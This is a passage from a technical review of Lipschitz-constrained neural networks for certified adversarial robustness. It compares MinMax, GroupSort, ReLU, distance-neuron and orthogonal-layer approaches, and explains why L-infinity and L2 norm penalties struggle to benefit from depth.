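MinMax computes |x| as the larger of x and −x. The first matrix is the column (1, −1), and the second is the row (0, 1), which picks out the larger value. Both have an L-infinity norm of 1, so the layerwise bound is tight. Theorem 1 does not apply because sorting can increase intrinsic variability. The functions x and −x each have an intrinsic variability of 2, while their maximum, |x|, has 4.

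Extra depth can then add turns without raising the layerwise bound. Each layer folds the function once more, giving |x|, then | |x| − 1/2 |, and so on. Three folds produce seven turns with a layerwise bound of 1, whereas by Theorem 1 any ReLU network that computes the same function needs a bound of at least 8.

Anil and colleagues compared the activations after training by fitting networks with spectral-norm limits to a cone of slope 1 in many dimensions. They scored the fit by an estimate of the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A perfect fit scores 1.

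| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MinMax | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ReLU networks improved a little with depth, which fits the slow gain in the rotation construction. MinMax networks also needed depth, but started much higher. FullSort was already perfect at depth 3. The scores depend on how well training went as well as on what each network can represent, so they do not directly measure a limit.

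### Networks that can approximate every Lipschitz function

Anil and colleagues prove that MinMax networks can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function arbitrarily closely on a bounded set of inputs. They first show that a single linear layer can match any two values that a 1-Lipschitz function could take at two given points. They then show that any two networks can be run side by side, with an added MinMax layer that returns the larger or smaller of their outputs. By a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result on approximating functions, such combinations come arbitrarily close to every 1-Lipschitz function. The proof sets no limit on depth, since each new maximum or minimum adds a layer.

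The theorem covers inputs measured in any Lp norm, including L2, but it limits the later matrices in L-infinity. Running two networks side by side leaves their largest row sum unchanged but can raise the spectral norm. Anil and colleagues left open whether MinMax networks remain universal if every matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1. They also show how to build MinMax from absolute values under this constraint. Replacing each absolute value with the rotating ReLU layers described earlier gives a plain ReLU network that approximates the MinMax network with the same L2 bound of 1. In L2, then, ReLU's disadvantage compared with MinMax is that it needs more layers.

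The three-layer theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows how width can take the place of depth in L-infinity. Any continuous function made of flat pieces is a minimum of several maximums, each taken over a group of the pieces. The first layer of their network computes all the pieces, and its biases shift each group into a separate range of values, so that one FullSort sorts every group at once. The second layer picks out the maximum of each group, and the second sort finds the smallest of those. A function with more pieces needs a wider network, but three layers are still enough.

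Cohen and colleagues also trained networks on points from two-dimensional spirals with an L-infinity penalty, and estimated their slack from the steepest gradient on a fine grid. The estimate was 3.17 for the best ReLU network, 2.76 for a four-layer MinMax network, 1.41 for a two-layer FullSort network and 1.20 for a three-layer network that sorted groups of ten. Group size seems to matter more than depth here, although the networks also differed in other settings.

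Eckstein (2020), in *Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions*, proves that ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a true Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded set, in any norm. ReLU itself is therefore not the obstacle if one limits the true constant. The proof makes the target slightly less steep and smooths it, then approximates its values and slopes together. Reducing the steepness keeps small errors in the slopes from pushing the network's constant above 1. For the zigzag with n turns, such a network has a true constant of 1 but an L-infinity layerwise bound of about n + 1 or more, so the layerwise bound cannot fully certify the network's robustness. The theorem does not include a method for training such networks or computing their constants, or a formula for their width.

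Skip connections offer another way to keep ReLU. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study residual blocks of the form

x − τ · Wᵀ · ReLU(Wx + b), with ‖W‖ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2, in L2.

Adding the bounds of a block's two paths would give up to 1 + 2 = 3, but the block's true constant is at most 1. With one unit of full norm and τ = 2, the block folds space along a plane. Points on one side stay where they are, and points on the other side are reflected across it. Folding never moves two points further apart. If the plane is where two inputs are equal, the fold swaps them whenever they are in the wrong order, which is what MinMax does.

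Murari and colleagues prove two universality results. In the first, width and depth can both grow, and the whole network must be 1-Lipschitz, but the opening linear map has no norm limit of its own. In the second, every layer has an explicit limit and the width is fixed at d + 3 for d inputs. Of these units, d carry a copy of the input forward, and the other three compute the flat pieces one at a time while keeping a running maximum or minimum, so depth grows with the number of pieces.

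Shi and colleagues keep plain ReLU layers but calculate the norm product differently. Their split spectral norm product takes into account that two units with exactly opposite inputs, such as x and −x, are never active together. They prove that, with this product and the width fixed, deeper networks approximate sufficiently smooth functions with ever smaller errors. They report that an earlier analysis by Jiao, Wang and Yang, which used a product of L-infinity norms, gave an error bound that did not fall as the network grew.

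The table gives the assumptions behind each result. All the results concern networks with a single output on a bounded set of inputs, and depth means the number of linear layers unless otherwise stated.

| Result | Activation | Input norm | What the authors limit | Depth | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues | MinMax | Any Lp | Norm of each matrix, in L-infinity after the first | Grows | Grows |
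| Cohen and colleagues | FullSort | L-infinity | L-infinity norm of each matrix | 3 | Grows |
| Eckstein | ReLU | Any | True constant | 2 | Grows |
| Murari and colleagues, first result | ReLU with skip connections | L2 | Norms within blocks, and the true constant of the whole network | Blocks grow in number | Grows |
| Murari and colleagues, second result | ReLU with skip connections | L2 | Norms in every layer | Blocks grow in number | d + 3 |
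| Shi and colleagues | ReLU | L2 | Split spectral norm product | Grows | Fixed |

None of these theorems proves that a Lipschitz network must be deep. Depth supplies the additional pieces when the width is fixed, but two or three layers can be enough if the width can grow. A deeper network may still need fewer units, as the repeated folds suggest, but universality theorems do not establish how many units or layers a set of images requires.

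They also do not guarantee that training finds the networks they describe. On MNIST, Cohen and colleagues got their best L-infinity certificates from two-layer GroupSort networks, although three-layer networks can in principle certify the training images much more strongly. The researchers saw no sign of overfitting and concluded that optimisation was the main difficulty.

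## Why is the L-infinity penalty so hard to optimise in a deep network?

Huster and colleagues reported the difficulty but did not explain its cause. In principle, their deeper networks could at least have matched the two-layer one. Inserting an identity matrix and another ReLU after the hidden layer leaves the output unchanged, because ReLU does not alter non-negative values. The identity has an L-infinity norm of 1, so the layerwise bound stays the same too. If a deep network of the same width ends up with a worse penalised loss than a shallow one, training has failed to find weights that would do at least as well.

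The explanations below are based on the penalty's formula, and the 2018 experiment tested none of them. Later researchers measured some of the same effects in other kinds of L-infinity training.

### The pull on each layer

The penalty is λ times the product of the layer norms. Its derivative with respect to one layer's norm is therefore

λ × (the product of all the other norms).

This derivative is the force with which the penalty pulls that norm down, and it depends on how large the other layers are.

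He initialisation, a common way to set the starting weights of a ReLU network, draws each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. This keeps signals at roughly the same size from layer to layer. At n = 500, the average weight has an absolute value of about 0.05, so a typical row has an absolute sum of about 25. The L-infinity norm is the largest of the 500 row sums, about 28, while the spectral norm of the same matrix is about 2.8.

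| Layers of 500 × 500 weights | L-infinity product | Pull on one L-infinity norm | L2 product | Pull on one L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 770 | 28λ | 8 | 2.8λ |
| 3 | 21,000 | 770λ | 23 | 8λ |
| 4 | 600,000 | 21,000λ | 64 | 23λ |

Even with the typical row sum of 25 in place of the largest, four layers would give a product of about 400,000.

Suppose λ is 0.001 and plain gradient descent uses a learning rate of 0.01. With two layers, the L-infinity penalty starts at 0.77, less than the cross-entropy of 2.3 that a network gets by giving ten classes equal scores. One step changes each affected weight by about 0.0003, a small fraction of its size. With four layers, the penalty starts at about 600, and one step changes each affected weight by about 0.21, four times the size of a typical weight. The weights overshoot zero and end up with the opposite sign and a larger magnitude, which raises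 the row's absolute sum from 28 to about 80. If this happens in all four layers at once, the penalty's next gradient is more than 20 times as large, and training diverges. With the L2 penalty and the same settings, the weights barely move.

A smaller λ prevents the explosion but makes the penalty too weak later in training. To start the four-layer penalty at 0.77 again, λ must be about 0.0000013. Once training has brought each norm down to 2, the product is 16 and the penalty is about 0.00002, which is negligible next to the classification loss. No fixed λ suits both the start and the end of training. In L2 the mismatch is much milder, since the norms start close to the values they need to reach.

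An optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts each weight's step to the recent size of its gradients, would limit the overshoot but would not correct the balance between the two parts of the loss. Penalising the logarithm of the product would make the penalty's gradient for each layer independent of the other layers, but the logarithm falls without limit as a layer's weights approach zero, so it would need a floor. Another option is to increase λ gradually. Tsuzuku and colleagues needed a gradual start even in L2, which is indirect evidence that the scale of the penalty matters early in training.

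### One row at a time

The L-infinity norm of a weight matrix is its largest absolute row sum, so the penalty's gradient acts only on that row, pushing each of its weights towards zero equally. In a 500-by-500 matrix, the penalty changes only 500 of the 250,000 weights in a step. When another row's sum becomes the largest, the penalty acts on that row instead. Lowering the norm from 28 to 10 therefore requires lowering nearly every row in turn, while the classification loss can change all of them at every step.

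The gradient of the spectral norm also shrinks only the direction that the matrix stretches most. But that direction generally involves every row and column, so the gradient spreads over the whole matrix in small amounts.

The product of the layer norms also falls to zero as soon as one of them does. The pull on a layer equals λ times the whole product divided by that layer's own norm, so it is stronger on layers with smaller norms. The output layer is particularly vulnerable in L-infinity because the penalty has far fewer rows to shrink to lower its norm. On MNIST it has ten rows, one for each digit, while a hidden layer here has 500. Once the output weights reach zero, the network gives the same scores for every image, and the earlier layers receive no gradient from the classification loss.

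Whether training can leave this state depends on how loose the bound is. A small move away from zero weights lowers the classification loss according to how much the scores actually change, but raises the penalty according to how much the layer norms allow them to change. If the bound is very loose, the move can increase the total loss even when λ is small. A deep network could therefore get stuck at a constant function with a λ at which a shallow network would still train. Huster and colleagues do not say whether this happened in their experiments.

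### Few matrices preserve L-infinity length

Replacing the penalty with a constraint removes the exploding product, but L-infinity training is still difficult. Anil and colleagues limited each matrix in their GroupSort networks to an L-infinity norm of 1, and Cohen and colleagues still found optimisation to be the main obstacle. The matrices that this limit allows may be part of the problem.

Ideally, a layer with norm 1 would preserve the size of every perturbation, so that no margin is lost. In L-infinity, the only square matrices that do this are signed permutations, which have a single 1 or −1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. If one input changes by 1, some output must also change by 1, so that output's row has a weight of 1 or −1 on that input. Because the norm is 1, the absolute weights in the row sum to at most 1, so its other weights are zero. Each input needs a different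 row, and there are as many rows as inputs, so every row has this form.

A signed permutation only reorders its inputs and flips some of their signs. No continuous path of length-preserving matrices connects one signed permutation to another, so gradient descent can only move between them through matrices that shrink some inputs. In L2, by contrast, the length-preserving matrices are the orthogonal ones, which include all rotations. For 500 inputs, they form a continuous family with 124,750 degrees of freedom. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses this continuity to update the weights directly within the orthogonal family, in networks with one to two billion parameters.

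Dense layers shrink signals severely under an L-infinity limit. If 500 random weights with mean zero are scaled so that their absolute values sum to 1, the output is typically about 1.25/√500, or 5.6%, of the size of the inputs, because positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. After four such layers, about a hundred-thousandth of the signal remains, before any loss from the activations. Gradients shrink by the same factor at each layer on the way back, so the first of the four layers would receive about 0.02% of the gradient that reaches the last.

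Scaling the weights up restores the signal, but it multiplies the layerwise bound by about 18 per layer. Training can do better than random weights by making rows sparse or matching the weights' signs to inputs that change together. But it has to find such patterns in every layer, starting from a network whose early layers get almost no gradient.

### A limit that better training would not remove

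Better optimisation cannot recover all of the missing robustness, because an L-infinity bound also restricts which functions the network can represent. Theorem 1 shows that the bound limits how often a ReLU network can change slope. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that covers every activation, including ReLU, that acts on each unit separately and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

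Their theorem concerns functions of d variables that are each 0 or 1. A simple example is logical OR, which gives 1 if any variable is 1. The all-zero input is at L-infinity distance 1 from each of the d inputs that contain a single 1, so a certified radius of 1/2 is possible for these inputs. The function that returns the largest variable achieves this radius by scoring the all-zero input 0 and the others 1, with a threshold halfway between.

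A network with L-infinity norms of at most 1 and elementwise activations cannot come close. We can show this for a network with a single score. If we switch on each of the d inputs alone and add up how far a unit moves from its value at the all-zero input, the total for a first-layer unit is at most its absolute row sum, which is at most 1. The activation cannot increase any of these movements. A unit in the next layer combines earlier units with absolute weights that sum to at most 1, so its total is also at most 1, and the same holds at any depth. The score's movements therefore add up to at most 1, so at least one input moves it by no more than 1/d, and the certified radius on this dataset is at most 1/(2d).

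For 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, that is about 0.0006 instead of 0.5. The theorem extends the limit to every non-constant function of 0s and 1s that ignores the order of its inputs, with a suitable dataset for each function. It also applies to networks trained with the penalty, because dividing a ReLU network's scores by its layerwise bound doesn't change the certified radii. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues regard the theorem as an explanation for the weak L-infinity certificates on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, although MNIST is not one of the constructed datasets.

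MinMax networks avoid the limit because their activation compares units with one another. The same paper proves, however, that some functions of d binary inputs require a MinMax network whose depth grows in proportion to d, and L-infinity training works badly in deep networks.

### Neurons that measure distance

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, avoided weight matrices altogether. Each unit in their network computes

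u(x) = ‖x − w‖ + b, with the norm in L-infinity.

The unit stores a point w and measures how far the input is from it. By the triangle inequality, moving the input by a distance d changes that distance by at most d. This holds for every unit in a layer, so the largest change among them is also at most d, and the whole network is 1-Lipschitz in L-infinity at any depth. The network therefore needs no penalty on a product of norms and no separate activation. The construction would not work in L2, where the changes of many units add up.

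A single unit can compute the largest input, which elementwise activations fail to do in the OR example. If every coordinate of w is −C for a large C, the distance is the largest input plus C, and the bias subtracts C. Such networks can also provably approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a bounded set, with width d + 2 for d inputs.

The trouble returns in the gradients. The distance depends only on the coordinate in which x and w differ most, so each unit passes a gradient to just one weight and one input. When the authors trained the network directly from random weights, fewer than 1% of its parameters changed in an epoch. Their remedy was to replace the L-infinity distance during training with an Lp distance,

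(|x₁ − w₁|ᵖ + … + |x_d − w_d|ᵖ)^(1/p),

in which every coordinate contributes to the gradient. As p grows, the largest difference dominates and the formula approaches the L-infinity distance. On CIFAR-10 they trained for 100 epochs at p = 8, raised p to 1,000 over the next 650, and used the exact distance for the last 50.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues used distance networks with five layers for MNIST and six for CIFAR-10, with 5,120 units in each hidden layer. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the distance network reached a CRA of 92.6%. The GroupSort network of Anil and colleagues reached 2.0%, although its clean accuracy was only about 1.5 points lower. Zhang's group suspects that GroupSort lagged mainly because training must repeatedly project its weight matrices back within the norm limit, but did not test this.

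They did test how depth interacts with the starting weights, on CIFAR-10. An identity start sets the weights so that each layer initially copies its input, as in the argument that opens this section. The table gives clean accuracy, the only measure they report for this comparison.

| Layers | Random start, training set | Random start, test set | Identity start, training set | Identity start, test set |
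|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.0% | 55.8% | 65.9% | 56.6% |
| 7 | 63.8% | 56.8% | 66.6% | 57.1% |
| 10 | 58.7% | 55.0% | 68.8% | 57.2% |

With random initialisation, the ten-layer network fits the training images worse than the five-layer one, which is a failure of optimisation. Identity initialisation fixes this, but going from five to ten layers still adds only 0.6 points on test images.

### Smoothing brings the product back

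With the Lp distance, the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant grows with depth. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) shows that a layer with d inputs is no longer 1-Lipschitz in L-infinity when it uses the Lp distance. Its constant can be as large as d^(1/p), and the constants multiply across layers. The bound is about 568 for the six-layer CIFAR-10 network at p = 8, and by the same formula it would be about 8 for a two-layer network of that width.

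This matters because the original training used a hinge loss, which gives no incentive to increase an image's margin beyond a set threshold. A margin that guarantees robustness in a 1-Lipschitz network guarantees very little when the Lipschitz constant is in the hundreds. The network therefore learns the wrong solution early, and when p becomes large the gradients are too sparse to correct it. At the end of training, only 1.62% of the training images had a margin above the threshold. Training for 4,000 epochs left the share below 2.5%.

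The revised training method replaces the loss and keeps the architecture. While p is small, the loss is mostly cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding larger margins. Cross-entropy then fades out in favour of a hinge loss that ignores misclassified images. The table shows how much training choices affected the results of the same six-layer network on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | CRA |
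|---|---|---|
| Exact L-infinity distance throughout | 28.2% | 7.0% |
| Gradually raised p | 55.6% | 32.6% |
| Gradually raised p, identity start and matching weight decay | 56.8% | 33.3% |
| Gradually raised p with the new loss | 54.3% | 40.1% |

This is the clearest experimental evidence that sparse gradients can ruin L-infinity training, but it comes from distance units. The row-sum penalty's gradient is also sparse, but in a ReLU network the classification loss still sends gradients to all the weights of the active units.

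Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also prove that if training images of different classes always lie more than 2r apart in L-infinity distance, a two-layer distance network with one hidden unit per training image can certify all of them at radius r. Each hidden unit stores one image, and each output finds the nearest stored image of its class. Like the function behind Proposition 1, this network memorises its training set, so the theorem does not guarantee good results on new images. But if the network is wide enough, a lack of depth cannot explain poor certificates on the training images.

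Their 2022 paper combines distance units and GroupSort in a network called SortNet. Each SortNet unit shifts its inputs, sorts their absolute values and takes a weighted sum. The weights belong to ranks in the sorted order instead of particular inputs. In the practical version, they are proportional to 1, ρ, ρ², ..., where 0 ≤ ρ < 1. At ρ = 0, the unit uses only the largest absolute value, which makes it a distance unit.

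Training can avoid the sort by keeping each value with probability 1 − ρ and taking the largest of those kept. The second-largest value is then chosen with probability (1 − ρ)ρ, the third-largest with probability (1 − ρ)ρ², and so on, so the average result is the geometric weighted sum. Different inputs receive a gradient on different passes. Zhang and colleagues report that SortNet gives better certificates than earlier Lipschitz networks on several datasets. On a variant of ImageNet, it also beat the best previous result with 22 times less training time.

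### Interval bounds lose tightness with depth too

Abuduweili and Liu certified their MNIST networks with interval bound propagation, which works on ordinary ReLU networks, one image at a time. It tracks a range of possible values for each unit. The ranges in a layer form a box, with a centre and a radius for each unit. A linear layer maps the centre in the usual way and multiplies the radii by |W|, the matrix of absolute weights. The method then applies ReLU to both ends of each range.

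If we ignore the activations, the final radii are ε times the row sums of |Wₙ| · … · |W₁|. These sums cannot exceed the product of the layers' L-infinity norms, so the interval bound is at least as tight as the layerwise bound. It still ignores cancellation, because it takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices. For a linear network, multiplying the matrices first and then taking absolute values would give the smallest box that contains the true outputs.

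Mao, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, define tightness as the radius of this smallest box divided by the radius of the propagated one, so a value of 1 means the interval bound is exact. For two random linear layers with 500 units between them, they calculate an expected tightness of 0.056. This equals 1.25/√500, the factor by which a dense random row shrinks a signal, and the same cancellation causes both. At starting weights, tightness falls exponentially with depth. They prove this for linear networks and confirm it by measurement for ReLU networks. For seven linear layers of width 500, their formula gives at most 0.056³, or about 0.0002.

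Changing the scale of the starting weights does not improve tightness, because it multiplies both boxes by the same factor. In 2021, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues proposed a scale that keeps the propagated boxes the same size from layer to layer. This prevents the bounds from exploding at the start of training, much as a smaller initial scale would for the product penalty, but leaves them just as loose relative to the true outputs.

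Training on the interval bounds raises tightness but lowers accuracy. Mao and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. Ordinary adversarial training gave a tightness of 0.001 and a clean accuracy of 81.2%, while interval training gave 0.80 and 63.0%. For the bound to be exact for two linear layers, all paths from a given input to a given output must have the same sign. If the matrices are d × d and their product has no zero entries, only 2d − 1 of the product's d² signs can be chosen freely, which is 999 of 250,000 when d = 500.

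As depth increased from 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10, the share of training images that the interval bound certified rose up to 7 layers and then fell. Tightness after training was lowest at 7 layers and rose again in deeper networks. The paper infers that training a deeper network forces its bounds to become tight again, which restricts what the network can fit. Overfitting cannot explain the decline in the certified share, because it was measured on training images. Increasing width gave steady but diminishing gains up to 16 times the standard width.

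On test images, widening the network brought small gains in most cases. Doubling the width of a seven-layer network under interval training raised CRA from 55.9% to 56.2% at 2/255 but lowered it from 34.2% to 34.0% at 8/255. Under SABR, which propagates smaller boxes around adversarial inputs during training, doubling the width raised CRA from 62.8% to 63.3% at 2/255 and from 34.1% to 35.0% at 8/255.

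De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that the loosest methods for bounding the outputs of ReLU networks have worked best during training, because their bounds change more smoothly as the weights change. The L-infinity penalty is looser than interval bounds but lacks this smoothness, because its gradient jumps from row to row.

### How deep are today's L-infinity networks?

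The networks with strong deterministic L-infinity certificates remain shallow. The table compares two approaches on CIFAR-10. The SABR figures come from networks twice the standard width, which Mao and colleagues certified with a complete verifier after training.

| Network | Layers | CRA at 2/255 | CRA at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance network with the new loss (2021) | 6 | 54.1% | 40.1% |
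| SABR (2024) | 7 | 63.3% | 35.0% |

Verifying each image separately works better at the smaller radius, but the distance network does better at the larger one, where a Lipschitz limit over the whole input space restricts the network less relative to the guarantee it provides.

Recent work has changed the training signal more than the depth. De Palma trains a certified ReLU network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained network with the same architecture, and reports a better trade-off between clean accuracy and CRA. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also uses an adversarially trained teacher. Both teacher and student are seven-layer convolutional networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes).

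## Why does the L2 penalty train and still gain little from depth?

The L2 penalty avoids the worst optimisation problems of the L-infinity penalty, but Huster and colleagues still saw only a mild gain from extra layers. A likely reason is that a limit on the largest singular value lets each layer weaken the gradient a little, and these reductions multiply with depth. The network's actual slope then falls well below its layerwise bound.

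### How layers shrink the gradient

Training passes the gradient of the loss backwards through the network. At a ReLU, the entries for inactive units become zero. At a linear layer, the gradient is multiplied by the transpose of the weight matrix, which scales its component along each singular direction by the matching singular value. If the largest singular value of every weight matrix is 1, the gradient keeps its length or gets shorter at each layer. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) calls this shortening gradient norm attenuation.

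The same steps determine how steeply a class score changes with the image, because that slope is also a gradient passed back from the score to the input.

How much the gradient shrinks depends on the singular values below the largest. A 500-by-500 matrix with He initialisation has a spectral norm of about 2.8, but it stretches a typical vector by a factor of only about 1.4. Dividing the matrix by 2.8 brings its spectral norm to 1, and the scaled matrix then halves the length of a typical gradient. ReLU also zeroes about half of the gradient's entries, which roughly halves its squared length and so multiplies its length by about 0.71.

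The table gives the fraction of the gradient's length that remains after several hidden layers of equal width. These are calculations for random weights, not measurements of trained networks.

| Hidden layers | Spectral norm 1, no activation | Spectral norm 1, ReLU | Orthogonal, ReLU | Orthogonal, MinMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.016 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.00003 | 0.03 | 1 |

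The fractions also apply to a penalised network, even though its norms can differ from 1. Multiplying a weight matrix by a constant scales the slope and the layerwise bound by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

This loss is far milder than in L-infinity and does not get worse as the layers get wider. The early layers of an L2 network therefore get a weak training signal that an optimiser can still use.

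### From a shallow slope to a small radius

For example, an image might lie at distance 2 from the decision boundary of a two-class network whose layerwise bound is 1. The score is zero at the boundary, so if its slope never exceeds 0.4 on the straight path to the image, the score there is at most 0.8. Because the bound is 1, the certified radius is also at most 0.8, even though the network may be robust up to a distance of 2. Brau and colleagues describe the ideal case, in which the score's gradient has length 1 in a region around the boundary. If the score is also smooth there, it equals the distance to the boundary, and the certificate is exact.

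Under a penalty, each unit of the Lipschitz bound adds λ to the loss but gives the network only a fraction of a unit of slope. An extra layer lets the network bend its decision boundary in more ways, but it can also reduce that fraction. This would explain why Huster and colleagues saw a mild gain from depth and poor certificates even on the training images.

A function whose gradient has length 1 can still give a poor certificate. A zigzag has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere, but its value stays small because the slope keeps changing sign.

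### What ReLU networks give up

Trained networks have much less slack than random ones. The four-layer network of Tsuzuku and colleagues had an estimated slack of only 1.42 after Lipschitz-margin training. But a ReLU network can reach, almost everywhere, the full slope that its Lipschitz bound allows only if it is linear.

Anil and colleagues measured this trade-off on MNIST. They trained a ReLU network and a GroupSort network with orthonormal weight matrices (all singular values equal to 1) and scaled both to a Lipschitz bound of 10. They then computed the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of all the class scores, at the training images. Its largest singular value is the steepest slope at an image. In the ReLU network, this value was closer to 8 than to 10, and the singular values overall ranged from 4 to 8. In the GroupSort network, the singular values ranged from 9 to 10.

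ReLU units were also active more often under a Lipschitz constraint, especially a tight one. Without a constraint, almost no unit was active on more than 40% of the training images. In the worst case under a constraint, about 10% of the units were active on every image and so contributed no nonlinearity. Anil and colleagues say it is unclear how this affects what the network can represent. Since the weights here were already orthonormal, the shortfall from 10 to 8 comes from ReLU alone.

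Both research groups compared the effect of the activation with that of the weights by estimating the Wasserstein distance between real images and the output of an image generator. This test is demanding because the function that gives the exact distance has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. Every estimate is a lower bound, so a higher one is closer to the true distance. Anil and colleagues used three-layer fully connected networks, and Li and colleagues used five convolutional layers on STL-10, a set of colour photographs.

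| Activation and weights | MNIST (Anil and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 (Anil and colleagues) | STL-10 (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, spectral normalisation | 0.95 | 1.12 | 7.06 |
| MinMax, spectral normalisation | 1.36 | 1.62 | 7.39 |
| ReLU, orthogonal | 1.40 | 1.39 | 8.28 |
| MinMax, orthogonal | 2.16 | 2.08 | 9.91 |

Spectral normalisation divides each matrix by its largest singular value. On MNIST, changing only the activation or only the weights raised the estimate by a little under half, and changing both more than doubled it. On STL-10, MinMax made little difference unless the convolutions were also orthogonal.

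Ordinary classification is much less sensitive to gradient norm preservation. With MinMax, Anil and colleagues got an MNIST test error of 1.25% with orthonormal weights and 1.26% with spectral normalisation, after choosing the best Lipschitz limit from values between 0.1 and 100. Gradient norm preservation matters when the network has to use nearly all the slope it is allowed, as it does for large certified radii.

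### Why doesn't training raise the small singular values?

A limit on the largest singular value permits all the others to equal 1. Anil and colleagues prove that if a network under spectral-norm limits has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, as the functions that matter most here do, every singular value of its matrices can be set to 1 without changing its output. This is because a direction with a smaller singular value cannot carry any of the gradient in such a network. In practice, however, they found that spectral normalisation rarely produces matrices whose singular values all equal 1.

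Li and colleagues give an example of how the optimiser can go wrong. Suppose that a diagonal matrix has entries a and b, neither of which may exceed 1, and that training tries to maximise 2a + b. The best solution is a = b = 1. Starting with a = 1, a gradient step of size α adds 2α to a and α to b. Normalisation then divides both by 1 + 2α, although only a was too large. The process settles where the division cancels the step:

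(b + α) / (1 + 2α) = b, which gives b = 1/2.

If the pull on a were ten times the pull on b, b would settle at 0.1. Clipping each singular value at 1 separately would avoid this, but Li and colleagues found that clipping required too much computation for large convolutional networks.

The example assumes that normalisation follows each gradient step, but in their experiments Li and colleagues normalised during the forward pass and differentiated through the division. In the example, this raises b relative to a until the two are equal. A penalty on the spectral norm shrinks only the larger entry, so it also makes them equal if λ is large enough. The example therefore cannot fully explain the small singular values in Li and colleagues' trained networks, and it is weak evidence about the 2018 penalty. A simpler cause may be that raising a singular value does little to reduce the loss when the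 loss barely depends on that direction.

### Certified accuracy with orthogonal convolutions

Li and colleagues tested whether orthogonal layers also improve certificates. They trained convolutional networks with a Lipschitz bound of 1, MinMax activations and a hinge loss, and changed only how the convolutions met the bound. The smaller network has two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and the larger one has four convolutional and three fully connected layers. They repeated each run five times. The L2 radius is 1.58 on MNIST and 36/255, or about 0.14, on CIFAR-10.

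| Network | Spectral normalisation, clean accuracy | Spectral normalisation, CRA | Orthogonal, clean accuracy | Orthogonal, CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | 96.9% | 43.0% | 97.5% | 45.8% |
| MNIST, 7 layers | 98.3% | 53.8% | 98.7% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 62.2% | 48.0% | 64.5% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 67.5% | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.3% |

Spectral normalisation had driven many singular values in the larger network's second layer to zero by the end of training, while the orthogonal layers kept all of theirs at 1. Orthogonal layers improved both clean accuracy and CRA in all four comparisons.

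If attenuation is the main obstacle to depth, the advantage of orthogonal layers should grow in the deeper network. It grew from 2.0 to 4.6 points of CRA on CIFAR-10, but shrank slightly on MNIST, from 2.9 to 2.6. The deeper network also has more than ten times as many parameters, so depth is not the only difference.

On MNIST, the dataset used in the 2018 experiment, depth adds little certified robustness even when gradients keep their norm. A three-layer fully connected network with orthonormal weights reached a CRA of 54.5%, less than two points below the seven-layer convolutional network. On CIFAR-10 the gap was more than eight points, though some of that must come from the convolutions rather than depth.

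The certificates also remain far from tight at the larger radius. The seven-layer MNIST network withstood a gradient-based attack of size 1.58 on 86.4% of test images, 30 points above its certified accuracy. The true robust accuracy lies between the two figures. On CIFAR-10, where the radius is much smaller, the gap was about six points. The zigzag shows how such a gap can arise in a network that preserves gradients, because the gradient has its full length at every point but changes direction on the way to the boundary.

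Preserving the gradient also doesn't remove the need to train the convolutions. When Li and colleagues froze the orthogonal convolutions at their random starting weights and trained only the fully connected layers, the larger network's CRA on CIFAR-10 fell from 58.3% to 27.5%.

### What orthogonality costs

The cheapest way to get nearly orthogonal matrices is another penalty. Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a term

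(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

for each weight matrix, where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries and I is the identity matrix. Unlike the penalty of Huster and colleagues, this term pushes small singular values up as well as large ones down.

Brau and colleagues show that when β and the learning rate are both 1/2, a gradient step on this term alone is the same as one step of an older algorithm by Björck and Bowie, which finds the closest orthogonal matrix. Each step turns a singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999.

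Parseval networks take far smaller steps. Anil and colleagues cite a strength of 0.0003 as typical. At that strength, a singular value would need more than 8,000 steps to get from 0.5 to 0.99, even if the classification loss did not interfere. If training stops early, the matrices may still be far from orthogonal.

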